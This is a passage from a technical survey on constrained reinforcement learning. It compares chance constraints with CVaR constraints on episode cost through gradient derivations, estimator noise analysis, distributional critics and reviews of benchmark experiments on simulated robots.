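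Chow and colleagues give an algorithm for each constraint. In both, a multiplier λ sets the price of violating the constraint. If R is the total reward of an episode, the penalised objectives (Lagrangians) are

chance: E[R] − λ · ( P(C > d) − α )

CVaR: E[R] − λ · ( ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/α − d )

The agent adjusts the policy parameters θ to raise the objective and λ to lower it. Under CVaR, it also adjusts the threshold ν to raise the objective.

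To improve the policy, the agent needs the gradient of an expected value E[f(ξ)], where f scores a whole episode ξ. This expected value is the sum of P_θ(ξ) · f(ξ) over all possible episodes. Since the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P,

∇E[f(ξ)] = E[ f(ξ) · ∇log P_θ(ξ) ]

The probability of an episode is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ, so

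∇log P_θ(ξ) = Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

The agent can compute this sum without knowing the transition probabilities. It runs N episodes, multiplies each episode's sum by that episode's score, and averages. The scores are

chance: R − λ if C > d, and R otherwise

CVaR: R − (λ/α) · (C − ν)⁺

An episode with a high score makes its actions more likely in future, and one with a low score makes them less likely.

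After each batch, the CVaR algorithm updates ν, θ and λ. It raises ν if more than a fraction α of the episodes have a cost of at least ν and lowers it if fewer do, so ν moves towards the VaR of the current policy. It then moves θ along the estimated gradient. Finally, it raises λ if the estimated CVaR is above d and lowers it if the estimate is below d, keeping λ at or above zero.

The step sizes for all three updates shrink over time, slowest for the threshold ν, faster for the policy parameters θ, and fastest for λ. The threshold can therefore settle while the policy barely changes, and the policy can settle while λ barely changes. The chance-constrained algorithm has no threshold to learn, so it needs only two step-size schedules. It raises λ whenever more than a fraction α of the batch goes over budget.

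Chow and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy with probability 1. They assume that episodes have a bounded length, that the action probabilities vary smoothly with θ, and that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. The guarantee is the same for both constraints, so it is not a reason to prefer CVaR. It also does not bound the number of episodes the agent needs. Chow and colleagues set the number of sampled trajectories to 500,000 in one test problem, where a buyer has 20 steps to purchase a good.

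Gradients from whole episodes are especially noisy when episodes are long. Chow and colleagues therefore also give actor-critic versions, in which a second function, the critic, learns to predict future penalised costs from the augmented state. For CVaR, this lets the policy update at every step, although the penalty is still applied only at the end of the episode. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues combine an earlier version of the CVaR gradient with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular deep learning algorithm, and call the result CPPO.

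### What each episode contributes

Suppose a batch has 100 episodes, with d = 25 and α = 0.05. Two episodes have a cost of 35, three have a cost of 22, and the next highest cost is 20. The VaR is then 20, and we assume ν has reached it.

| Episode cost | Number of episodes | Penalty under the chance constraint | Penalty under CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2 | λ | 300λ |
| 22 | 3 | 0 | 40λ |
| 20 or less | 95 | 0 | 0 |

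The chance constraint doesn't penalize the near misses at 22, while CVaR penalizes them slightly and the overruns more. The chance-constraint algorithm lowers λ because 2% of the episodes are over budget, which is below α, but the CVaR algorithm raises λ because CVaR is 27.2, which is above d.

A penalty that takes only two values is least useful when nearly all episodes fall on the same side of the budget. At the start of training, every episode may be over budget and so receive the same penalty, which on average has no effect on the gradient. A CVaR penalty is still larger for the worst episodes than for the merely bad ones. Late in training, there may be too few violations. If the violation probability is 0.001, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violation, so the chance constraint contributes nothing to the policy's gradient in those batches.

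Like the chance constraint, the CVaR constraint must be learned from a small fraction of the data. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.02, only about 20 episodes inform the estimate of the tail. An agent that uses its full allowance under the chance constraint also goes over budget in about 20 episodes, so the two methods have equally many informative episodes. If instead the CVaR constraint holds with equality and costs are exponentially distributed, about seven episodes go over budget, while the CVaR tail still contains about 20. For well-behaved costs, then, CVaR offers at most two or three times as many informative episodes.

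### How noisy the estimates are

Tangri and Calliess compare the noise in these estimates with that of their own Cantelli constraint, which uses only the mean and variance of the episode cost. Their measure is the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For the violation probability p itself, estimated as the share of N episodes that go over budget, this is

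p(1 − p)/N ÷ p² = (1 − p)/(pN)

With 1,000 episodes and p = 0.01, the relative variance is 0.099, so the standard error is 31% of p. With p = 0.001, the standard error is as large as p.

Tangri and Calliess extend this reasoning to the constraint values and their gradients. The relative variance of each estimate is roughly one divided by the expected number of episodes that contribute to it. Let f be the probability that an episode has any cost. The last column below uses N = 1,000, p = 0.01, α = 0.02 and f = 0.6.

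| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Order of relative variance | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, by counting violations | C > d | 1/(pN) | 10 |
| CVaR | C > VaR | 1/(αN) | 20 |
| Cantelli | C > 0 | 1/(fN) | 600 |

As α falls towards zero, a policy that satisfies the chance constraint must have a smaller p, so the first two estimates get noisier, but the Cantelli estimate does not if f stays the same. Tangri and Calliess observed this pattern on their icy grid world, even though the algorithms there used critics, which the analysis leaves out.

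The analysis assumes that episodes are independent, costs are never negative, VaR is positive, and the cost distribution has no atom at VaR. The gap between each constraint value and its limit must also stay in proportion to the part estimated from samples. For the chance constraint, this means p remains a fixed fraction of α. For the constraint based on Cantelli's inequality, the terms that involve the mean and the mean square must not nearly cancel.

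The most important assumption limits how unequal the contributions to each estimate can be, by requiring their mean square to be at most a constant times the square of their mean. The ratio of these two quantities is 1 for the violation probability, because every violation counts equally. It is 2 for CVaR with exponential costs, which cancels much of the advantage in the number of episodes. It is infinite for the Pareto cost with a = 2, so the analysis does not apply.

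The Cantelli estimate is even more sensitive because it averages squared costs. Suppose every episode costs 1, except that one in 1,000 costs 1,000. All episodes contribute, so f = 1, but the rare ones account for almost all of the mean square. The ratio for the squared costs is then about 1,000, so their average is about as noisy as an estimate of the rare episode's probability. An agent that samples 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of seeing no rare ones, in which case it greatly underestimates the variance. Cantelli's advantage therefore depends on ordinary episodes being informative about the bad ones.

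The advantage also disappears when costs are sparse. If the fraction f of episodes with any cost is at most α, VaR is 0, and the CVaR estimate uses every episode that has a cost, as the Cantelli estimate does. For example, if 1% of episodes have a cost and α = 0.02, about ten episodes in 1,000 inform either estimate. Such sparse costs are common in tasks where a good policy rarely touches a hazard.

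Costs with an upper limit are an exception in CVaR's favour. As α falls, VaR and CVaR can both approach that limit, so the excess that the agent has to estimate shrinks to zero and the constraint value may become easier to estimate. The gradient does not become easier to estimate, because its relative variance is at least (1 − α)/(αN) for every policy.

### Learning the whole cost distribution

Many recent methods try to learn more from each episode by training a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of the future cost from a state and action rather than only its mean. The future cost equals the cost of the present step plus the discounted future cost from the next state, so the critic can use every step of every episode as a training example, whether or not the episode ends badly. Some algorithms can also reuse steps recorded under earlier policies, but the critic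 still cannot learn about an accident that is missing from its data.

**Gaussian critics.** The simplest distributional critic assumes that the future cost is normally distributed and predicts its mean and standard deviation. CVaR then has a closed formula:

CVaR = mean + k · standard deviation

where k is the normal density at the (1 − α) quantile, divided by α. At α = 0.02, k is 2.42. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) adopts this model because the algorithm needs a new CVaR value for every data point at every update. The paper acknowledges that a normal distribution has no heavy tail, but argues that this matters less in its driving task, where a collision limits how bad the outcome can be. *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (2023) trains a critic of the same kind with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which for two normal distributions depends only on the differences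 between their means and between their standard deviations.

Worst-case soft actor critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a Gaussian critic in a constrained problem. According to *GIN* (2022), WCSAC requires the Gaussian CVaR to be at most d at every state and action the agent encounters, and tunes a safety weight to enforce this.

A policy can satisfy the Gaussian CVaR constraint while violating both true constraints. Suppose the cost is 50 with probability 0.03 and 0 otherwise, with d = 25 and α = 0.02. The policy violates both constraints because its violation probability is 0.03 and its true CVaR is 50. But its mean of 1.5 and standard deviation of 8.5 give a Gaussian CVaR of about 22, which is below d. The Gaussian value can also be too high. If the cost is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, the true CVaR is 50 and the Gaussian CVaR is about 78.

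Tangri and Calliess found much larger errors, of up to six orders of magnitude, with budgets five or six standard deviations above the mean. When a Gaussian CVaR constraint holds with equality at α = 0.02, the budget is only 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, and Cantelli's inequality limits the violation probability to 14.6%. Even with a correctly estimated mean and variance, violations can therefore be up to about seven times as frequent as the designer intended, which is a serious error for a safety constraint but far less than a factor of a million.

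A quantile critic uses quantile regression to estimate the distribution without assuming its shape. To learn the 95% quantile, training penalizes the critic by 0.95 per unit when its estimate is too low and 0.05 per unit when it is too high. A small increase in the estimate lowers the average penalty as long as more than 5% of outcomes lie above it, so the average penalty is lowest at the level that 5% of outcomes exceed. The critic learns many quantiles this way, and the average of the highest ones estimates CVaR.

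A small tail level leaves few quantiles to average. One of the critics that Tetteh and Fleming tested has 32 quantiles, of which only about three belong to the worst 10%. At α = 0.02, the tail is smaller than the share of the distribution that a single quantile represents. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) avoids this problem with a network that takes the quantile level as an input, so it can produce as many quantiles from the tail as the algorithm needs.

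They also prove that if the root mean square error over all quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α. The worst case is when all of the error falls in the tail, so that a fraction α of the quantiles accounts for the whole mean square. With δ = 1, the bound is about 4.5 at α = 0.05 and 10 at α = 0.01. Data are scarcest in the tail, and producing more quantiles does not reduce δ if the training data contain few bad outcomes.

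Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2025) use a distributional cost critic in CVaR-constrained policy optimization (CVaR-CPO). The method builds on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which at each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and meet the estimated constraint. The small steps limit the damage from a bad estimate. Tangri and Calliess object that CVaR-CPO still derives its constraint gradients from only the worst fraction of trajectories.

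Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, train five ordinary cost critics on different random selections of the data and penalise actions for which the critics' estimates differ, instead of estimating the tail. This requires five outputs, compared with 32 for their quantile critic. But the differences measure uncertainty about the mean cost, not the randomness of the cost. Five well-trained critics could give the same mean cost for an action that causes a disaster one time in 1,000. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee.

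### Constraining the quantile directly

Imposing a chance constraint in the equivalent form VaR ≤ d avoids both the two-valued signal and the extra conservatism of CVaR. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) does this with an algorithm called QCPO. The difference between VaR and d measures how far the tail has to move. If every episode is over budget but the costs are falling, VaR falls too, while the violation probability stays at 1.

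The standard policy gradient theorem applies to expected sums of costs, so it does not directly apply to a quantile. Jung and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, one can add an extra cost to each step so that the expected sum of the original and extra costs equals the quantile. The extra cost depends on the policy, which would normally prevent the theorem from applying. They show that the extra cost of a nearby policy is a good approximation, so the algorithm can hold it fixed during a small update.

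To estimate the quantile, they fit a Weibull distribution to the tail:

P(C > x) = exp(−(x/b)ᵏ)

The critic learns the scale b and shape k of a Weibull distribution for each state. The tail is exponential when k = 1, shrinks about as fast as a normal tail when k = 2, and is heavier than exponential when k is below 1. A Weibull critic is more flexible than a Gaussian critic, but it cannot reproduce a Pareto tail, which eventually shrinks more slowly than any Weibull tail.

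Jung and colleagues assume that the cost distribution has no jumps or gaps. A count of unsafe steps violates this assumption, as does a cost that is either zero or very large. If a policy incurs a cost of 1,000 with probability close to α and zero otherwise, the estimated quantile can jump between 0 and 1,000 from one batch to the next.

Replacing the probability with a quantile also changes how the penalty method behaves. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe action with no reward or cost and a bold action that earns 10 and costs 50, with d = 25 and α = 0.1. The best policy that satisfies the constraint is bold in 10% of episodes and earns 1 on average. Its VaR is 0, which is below d, so the algorithm lowers λ. Once λ falls below 0.18, always being bold has the higher penalised objective, so VaR jumps to 50 and λ rises again. If the agent finds the best policy for each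 λ, it keeps switching between these two policies. The dual value is 5.5, compared with 1 when the penalty applied to the violation probability. The two forms of the constraint allow the same policies, but penalising the quantile creates a duality gap.

### Future cost and episode cost

In most of these methods, the critic predicts a different quantity from the one the designer wants to limit. Tetteh and Fleming point out that it estimates the discounted future cost from a given state and action, whereas the constraint in their evaluation applies to the undiscounted cost of the whole episode.

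Discounting alone can hide a large violation. Suppose an agent is unsafe on a random 10% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. The episode cost is about 100, four times a budget of 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected future cost never exceeds 10, so the agent can appear to be within budget in every state. Lowering the critic's budget from 25 to 2.5 would correct this for costs spread evenly over the episode, but not for costs that come in bursts.

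The critic also leaves out costs the agent has already incurred, unless the state includes them. Even without discounting, the tail of the distribution of future costs from each state differs from the tail for the whole episode's cost, as with the earlier robot that met its CVaR limit in each district but not overall.

Keswani and colleagues correct part of the mismatch by updating λ from the actual costs of recent episodes. The critic's estimates then determine which actions to penalise, and the observed costs determine how heavily. A higher λ compensates if the critic underestimates the cost of every action by the same factor, but if the critic ranks the actions wrongly, a higher λ only pushes the policy harder towards the wrong ones.

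Using observed costs brings back the problem of small samples. For some agents, Tetteh and Fleming updated λ from the CVaR of the last ten episodes' costs at α = 0.1, which is just the highest of the ten costs. For another algorithm, they fixed λ separately for each task, after an updated λ proved unstable in a single training run. A fixed λ avoids this instability but does not adjust to steer the agent's cost towards the budget, so the designer has to find a suitable value by testing.

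A more complete solution is to put the accumulated cost in the state and stop discounting. Tangri and Calliess do this for the Cantelli constraint in their experiments. If the agent has accumulated cost y and the next step costs c, the square of the total rises by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc

These increments add up to C² over the episode, so an ordinary critic can learn the mean of C². A cost of 1 adds 1 when y is 0 and 41 when y is 20, so further costs count more for an agent that has already incurred many. The method of Muni and colleagues divides the CVaR penalty among the steps in a similar way, but applies no penalty until the total cost passes ν.

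### How many samples are necessary

The recent theoretical bounds on learning with CVaR mostly concern a different problem, in which the agent optimises nested CVaR instead of meeting a constraint on the CVaR of the episode cost. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives the best known bound for finding a policy within ε of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

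|S| |A| / ( (1 − γ)⁴ α² ε² )

An ordinary problem without risk needs |S| |A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound for nested CVaR by 100. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) proves a lower bound showing that some problems unavoidably need very many samples when α is small. The lower bound falls to the ordinary level when α ≥ γ, but with γ = 0.99 this means averaging over at least the worst 99% of outcomes, so the constraint gives little protection against rare bad ones.

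In Lu and Yi's bound for chance constraints, the certification term grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin. The margin cannot exceed α, and if the designer keeps it at a fixed fraction of α, this term also grows as 1/α². The two bounds apply to different problems, so comparing them cannot show which constraint is easier to learn, but they do not support the idea that CVaR avoids the difficulty of rare events.

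CVaR's sensitivity to rare, large costs also makes a CVaR constraint harder to learn from samples. A learner has to observe the large cost at least once to distinguish a policy that never incurs a cost from one that incurs a cost of M just often enough to violate the constraint. This takes about M/(αd) episodes on average. With α = 0.05 and d = 25, that is 800 episodes if M is 1,000 and 800,000 if M is a million. A learner that has to enforce only the chance constraint does not need to distinguish between the two policies.

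## What experiments have found

So far, experiments have shown more about the weaknesses of learning algorithms than about the constraints. Agents trained under a CVaR constraint or a chance constraint often exceed the budget more frequently than the constraint allows. In some tasks, a stricter limit on mean cost controls the worst episodes as well as these constraints do.

### Training agents under both constraints

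Tangri and Calliess compared the two constraints directly by training agents to keep P(C > d) at or below 2% on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward, and the cost is the energy it draws from a battery (budget d = 150). In PointGoal, a robot drives to a target while avoiding hazardous areas (d = 100). In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile (d = 5.5).

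CPO, the first method in the table, applies the chance constraint directly. CPPO and CVaR-CPO limit CVaR at α = 0.02. Canary, Tangri and Calliess's own method, uses the Cantelli constraint. Each method trained 30 agents per task from different random seeds. The violation rate is the share of episodes over budget in the second half of training, and a run counts as safe if its own rate is at most 2%.

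| Task | Method | Constraint | Violation rate | Safe runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | CPO | chance | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | CVaR | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Canary | Cantelli | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | CPO | chance | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | CVaR | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
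| PointGoal | Canary | Cantelli | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | CPO | chance | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | CVaR | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | Canary | Cantelli | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

An unconstrained PPO agent went over budget in 69%, 51% and 31% of episodes on the three tasks. Except for CPPO on IcyLake, every method made overruns much rarer, even where it missed the target.

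On EcoAnt, both CVaR methods went over budget more often than the chance-constraint method and also earned less. This could not have happened if they had enforced their constraint. A policy whose CVaR is within budget at α = 0.02 exceeds the budget in at most 2% of episodes. All 30 CVaR-CPO runs exceeded it more often, so each must have broken the CVaR constraint for at least part of the second half of training. The 2% limit holds for the true CVaR, but the agents were constraining a trained estimate of it. If costs were exponentially distributed, enforcing the CVaR constraint exactly would lower the violation rate to about 0.7%. CVaR-CPO's rates were two to five times as high.

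CPO and CVaR-CPO are the most similar of the methods compared, because they use the same update rule and the same limit on the size of each policy change. CVaR-CPO had far fewer violations than CPO on PointGoal and IcyLake, slightly more on EcoAnt, and lower reward on all three. The stricter constraint may explain the drop in violations on the first two tasks, but CVaR-CPO also trains a distributional cost critic, which CPO lacks, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

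It is also unclear which constraint gives steadier training. Tangri and Calliess measured how much each agent's violation rate drifted during the second half of training, after subtracting the variation expected from counting a finite number of episodes. On EcoAnt, the standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points for CPO and 1.7 for CVaR-CPO. On PointGoal, it was 3.1 for CPO and 1.2 for CVaR-CPO. Canary's violation rate drifted least on every task.

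Poor tuning does not explain CPPO's failure on IcyLake. CPPO was the only method whose settings Tangri and Calliess chose by search, and all 12 combinations they tried on this task gave violation rates between 32% and 37%. Raising the penalty weight λ to its maximum had no effect. Small batches may be part of the reason. Each update uses 1,000 steps and a crossing takes at least six moves, so a batch holds at most 166 crossings, and the worst 2% is about three of them. CVaR-CPO trained on batches of the same size and did much better, which suggests that a critic can partly compensate for having so few samples.

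Canary was the only method with an average violation rate below 2% on every task. The loss in reward is clearest on EcoAnt, where Canary earned 81 and CPO earned 203, but CPO's violation rate was 15 times as high. CPO also aims for exactly 2%, which leaves no margin for error. A designer could add a margin by setting the target to 1%, but the comparison uses 2% for every method.

Canary could probably use a looser target. In a separate test on IcyLake, with 500 runs and a budget of 15, its violation rate settled at between a quarter and a half of the limit Tangri and Calliess set. Setting the limit at 4% might therefore produce a violation rate of 2% or less and earn more reward, but the guarantee would be only 4%. Part of the reward gap in the table arises because Canary's violation rate falls below its target while the other method's exceeds it.

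Some of Canary's runs on IcyLake were also much worse than its average violation rate of 1.6%. The standard error of that average is 0.7 percentage points across 30 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.8 points between runs. Since 26 of the runs were at or below 2%, a few of the other four must have been far above it. Someone who deploys a single trained agent would therefore need to test that agent rather than rely on the method's average.

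The results also call for caution because Tangri and Calliess designed the winning method and wrote their own versions of all three tasks. They measured violations during training, so the figures do not describe fixed, fully trained policies. They report no CVaR values, so the experiment shows how often each agent went over budget but not by how much. A designer who wants CVaR because severity matters cannot tell from these results which method to prefer.

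### The worst episodes under limits on the mean

Tetteh and Fleming measured how high costs were in the worst episodes, but did not train any agent on a chance constraint. They first trained agents on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, using five standard algorithms that limit mean cost, and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst ten episodes was between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25.

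These results are weaker evidence against mean-cost constraints than they seem. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost was also over budget, at between 47 and 87, so the algorithms failed to satisfy their own constraint. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, which had a mean cost within budget, at 19, but a cost of 139 in the worst tenth. However, it barely did the task, earning a reward of 2.9 while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

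Hou and colleagues trained 175 policies with seven methods on five tasks. They added an occasional large spike to a small cost for each action, so that policies would be likely to meet the budget on average but exceed it in the tail. Only 18 of the policies, about one in ten, did so.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on navigation:

- a critic that predicts whether the agent can stay safe from a given state, and tells it to pursue reward only where it can (13 training runs)
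- the remaining budget as part of the state, with a penalty in place of reward once the budget is spent (4 runs)
- a penalty weight λ that responds to the worst of the last ten episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation (12 runs)
- a quantile critic that estimates the CVaR of future cost for each state and action (9 runs)

None of the penalties worked. On PointGoal1, as the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where the last two kinds were tested, the worst-tenth cost stayed between 200 and 420.

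A strong conflict between safety and reward on these tasks would explain only the loss of reward. A robot that stopped outside every hazard in PointGoal1 should incur no further cost, so an agent that earns no reward and still has a worst-tenth cost of 130 has failed to learn even a safe but useless policy. Each configuration also had only one training run.

Another experiment suggests that the tail of the cost distribution on PointGoal1 can be made much lower. Keswani and colleagues trained WCSAC, which constrains CVaR, on the same task with the same budget. They report its mean cost, 3.17, but not its CVaR. When cost is never negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, so the worst tenth of episodes in their tests (α = 0.1) had an average cost of at most about 32, just above the budget. The reward was 5.5, so the agent still gave up a lot of reward for safety. The difference from 130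 probably comes from how the agents were trained.

### Locomotion tasks

Results were much better when the cost was speeding. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC on four simulated running robots. The method penalises the CVaR of future cost, estimated by quantile critics, and during training steers the agent towards actions that might have high reward and low cost. OQ-SAC kept the worst-tenth cost within budget in every run on three of the robots and in four of five runs on the fourth.

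The CVaR penalty does not seem to be the reason. The table compares OQ-SAC with a version that penalises mean cost instead, and with standard SAC under two limits on mean cost.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah worst tenth | Hopper reward | Hopper worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, mean cost limited to 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| SAC, lower limit on mean cost | 1,693 | within 25 | 1,000 | within 25 |
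| OQ-SAC, CVaR penalty | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, mean-cost penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |

With the mean-cost penalty, OQ-SAC controlled the tail equally well. It also earned more reward on Hopper, although results varied widely between runs. The rewards on HalfCheetah are not comparable, because the mean-cost version trained for twice as long. SAC controlled the tail once the limit on mean cost was 10 for HalfCheetah or 5 for Hopper, though these results come from single runs. A lower limit did not always help, as PPO with a mean-cost penalty exceeded the budget in the tail on HalfCheetah at every limit Tetteh and Fleming tried.

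If the robot in such a benchmark can avoid speeding altogether by running slightly slower, its cost is zero in every episode, so the mean, the violation probability and CVaR are all zero too. A task like this can show whether an algorithm learns to avoid a cost, but it provides little evidence about which measure of the cost to constrain, and so is weak support for recommending CVaR.

### Why some tails are easier to control

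Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail of its cost distribution while still earning reward when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In their tests, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, and the typical safe episode earned a reward of about 2,900. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

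Part of this explanation is true by definition. If the worst ten of 100 episodes average at most 25, then no more than ten can exceed 25, so at least 90% must be safe. The more informative part is that the reward must also come from these safe episodes. Each navigation episode has a new layout of hazards, and an agent may be able to stay safe and earn reward only in the easy layouts.

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their evidence cannot establish the cause. At least one method controlled the tail in every running task, but none did in any navigation task, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Most results come from three training runs, and each CVaR estimate is based on ten bad episodes.

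One experiment was meant to vary only the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one OQ-SAC agent trained for each number. The results show no clear trend, but we can use them to apply both constraints to the same trained agents. The last two columns below use α = 0.1 and the budget of 25.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes over budget | Worst-tenth cost | Chance constraint | CVaR constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
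| 1 | 27.9 | 10% | 40.9 | just met | not met |
| 2 | −0.4 | 6% | 116.2 | met | not met |
| 4 | 27.3 | 38% | 82.3 | not met | not met |
| 8 | 26.8 | 66% | 176.9 | not met | not met |
| 16 | 6.8 | 37% | 397.2 | not met | not met |

With two hazards, the agent went over budget in only six of 100 episodes, but those six must have had an average cost of at least 177, because the ten worst episodes averaged 116. It also earned no reward. The agent with one hazard earned full reward and just met the chance constraint in this sample, but it would fail the CVaR constraint because its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 41.

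The agents with four and sixteen hazards went over budget in 38% and 37% of episodes, but the sixteen-hazard agent's worst-tenth cost was almost five times as high. Violation rates alone would make the two agents look equally dangerous. The two constraints therefore disagree about ordinary benchmark agents as well as the invented policies in the opening comparison, even though nobody trained these agents to exploit either constraint.

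### CVaR against limits on the mean

Hou and colleagues include two PPO methods, one that gives extra weight to the worst episodes, as CVaR does, and one that limits only the mean. The table shows the average cost and the tail cost, both per step.

| Task | Mean limit: reward | Mean limit: mean cost | Mean limit: tail cost | CVaR weighting: reward | CVaR weighting: mean cost | CVaR weighting: tail cost |
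|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 18.8 | 1.461 | 2.013 | 17.1 | 0.021 | 0.053 |
| Button1 | 14.8 | 0.997 | 1.353 | 14.2 | 0.177 | 0.275 |
| Push1 | 0.41 | 0.435 | 1.332 | 0.19 | 0.128 | 0.284 |
| Hopper | 3,498 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 607 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Ant | 3,943 | 0.480 | 0.540 | 910 | 0.025 | 0.067 |

The CVaR method had a far lower tail cost on every task. Reward fell little on Goal1 and Button1, but by about four fifths on Hopper and Ant. The mean cost also fell, and on every task except Push1 it fell by about the same factor as the tail cost or a larger one. An agent that was more cautious throughout would produce the same pattern. Testing whether attention to the tail helped would require tightening the mean limit until both agents had the same mean cost, then comparing their tail costs. Hou and colleagues did not vary the budgets or retune the methods together, and they warn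 that the results describe these particular configurations.

Their tail estimates are also very rough. With 20 test episodes per policy, the worst 5% is a single episode, and a policy that has a disaster in 5% of its episodes will have none in the test 36% of the time. The cost spikes when the length of the robot's observation vector exceeds 15, which means something different for each robot, so the cost doesn't describe a physical danger.

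On each of the five tasks, no other method had both a higher average reward and a lower average tail cost than BCPPO, the method Hou and colleagues propose. This is a modest result, since a method can achieve it by being best on only one measure. BCPPO was at least as good on both measures in 13 of 30 comparisons, but the 95% confidence intervals supported an advantage on both in only three. On Ant, BCPPO's penalty for disagreement between critics was active in only 0.1% of the recorded updates, so it can hardly explain the results there.

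Keswani and colleagues tested Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic, their CVaR method, on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It had the lowest mean cost on seven, including one tie with WCSAC, and its mean cost was within the budget of 25 on all ten. The paper's tables don't report tail costs, even though the method constrains them. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid the mean cost was zero, so the observed tail cost was also zero. On Hopper the mean was 12.5 with a standard error of 23.4 across five runs, so at least one run must have gone well over budget.

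Lowering the tail level from 1, which is ordinary mean cost, to values as low as 0.2 reduced the average cost during training with little loss of reward. At level 1, the cost often hovered around the limit or exceeded it. This confirms that a CVaR constraint is stricter than a mean constraint with the same budget. The results don't show whether a mean constraint with a smaller budget would have done as well, as it did for SAC on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

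In a driving simulator with random traffic, Keswani and colleagues set the budget at 0.1, with a cost of 1 for each collision or departure from the road. All the methods settled at an average cost above 0.1, though Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic had the lowest. They therefore also missed the CVaR constraint, which is much stricter than a limit of 0.1 on the mean. If every accident costs at least 1, then at α = 0.2 a CVaR of 0.1 allows accidents in at most 2% of episodes, while a mean of 0.1 allows them in up to 10%.

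Different versions of WCSAC can perform very differently. On the Ant speed-limit task, Keswani and colleagues report a reward of 2,846, while Tetteh and Fleming report −683. Keswani and colleagues' version has a quantile critic. Tetteh and Fleming's has a Gaussian critic and a penalty weight fixed at 5 for every task, whereas they chose OQ-SAC's weight separately for each running robot, between 20 and 30. Since two versions of the same CVaR method can differ this much, a small difference between a CVaR method and another method is very weak evidence that either is better.

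### Planning with a known model

A planner that can simulate the uncertainty avoids most of the difficulties of learning, but it can still estimate its constraint inaccurately. Brudermüller and colleagues tested their planner in simulation and on a real robot arm, which had to move across a conveyor belt without touching a box that moved at random. Their comparison of CVaR with a chance constraint, described earlier, used a cost that recorded only whether a collision happened, so it does not test whether CVaR is worthwhile when severity varies.

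Their results for the ordinary sampled chance constraint are more relevant to learning. With few samples, the planner tended to select plans that broke the true limit. Suppose the limit is 20% and the planner simulates each plan 20 times. A plan with a true collision probability of 30% will pass, with four collisions or fewer, about 24% of the time. A planner that searches through hundreds of fast, risky plans will find some that pass by luck. Brudermüller and colleagues correct for this by allowing fewer collisions in the sample than the nominal limit, by a margin that depends on the number of samples. A learning algorithm also favours policies whose estimated risk is low, so the same bias may help explain why CPO missed its 2% target on all three tasks. CVaR estimates are open to the same bias, so a designer who uses them also needs a margin.

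### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison of chance and CVaR constraints would change only the constraint. Both agents would have the same state, including the cost so far, the same update rule, the same amount of tuning and the same kind of critic. If the CVaR agent has a distributional critic, the chance-constrained agent should have one too, since that critic can also estimate P(C > d).

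The test should also compare agents that are equally safe in practice. The experimenter could train each method with a range of limits, test the finished policies on fresh episodes, and make two plots, one of reward against the measured violation rate and one of reward against the measured CVaR. These would show which method is best for someone who cares about how often violations happen and which is best for someone who cares about how severe they are. Both plots should include a method that limits mean cost, trained with a range of budgets, because that approach did well on the running tasks.

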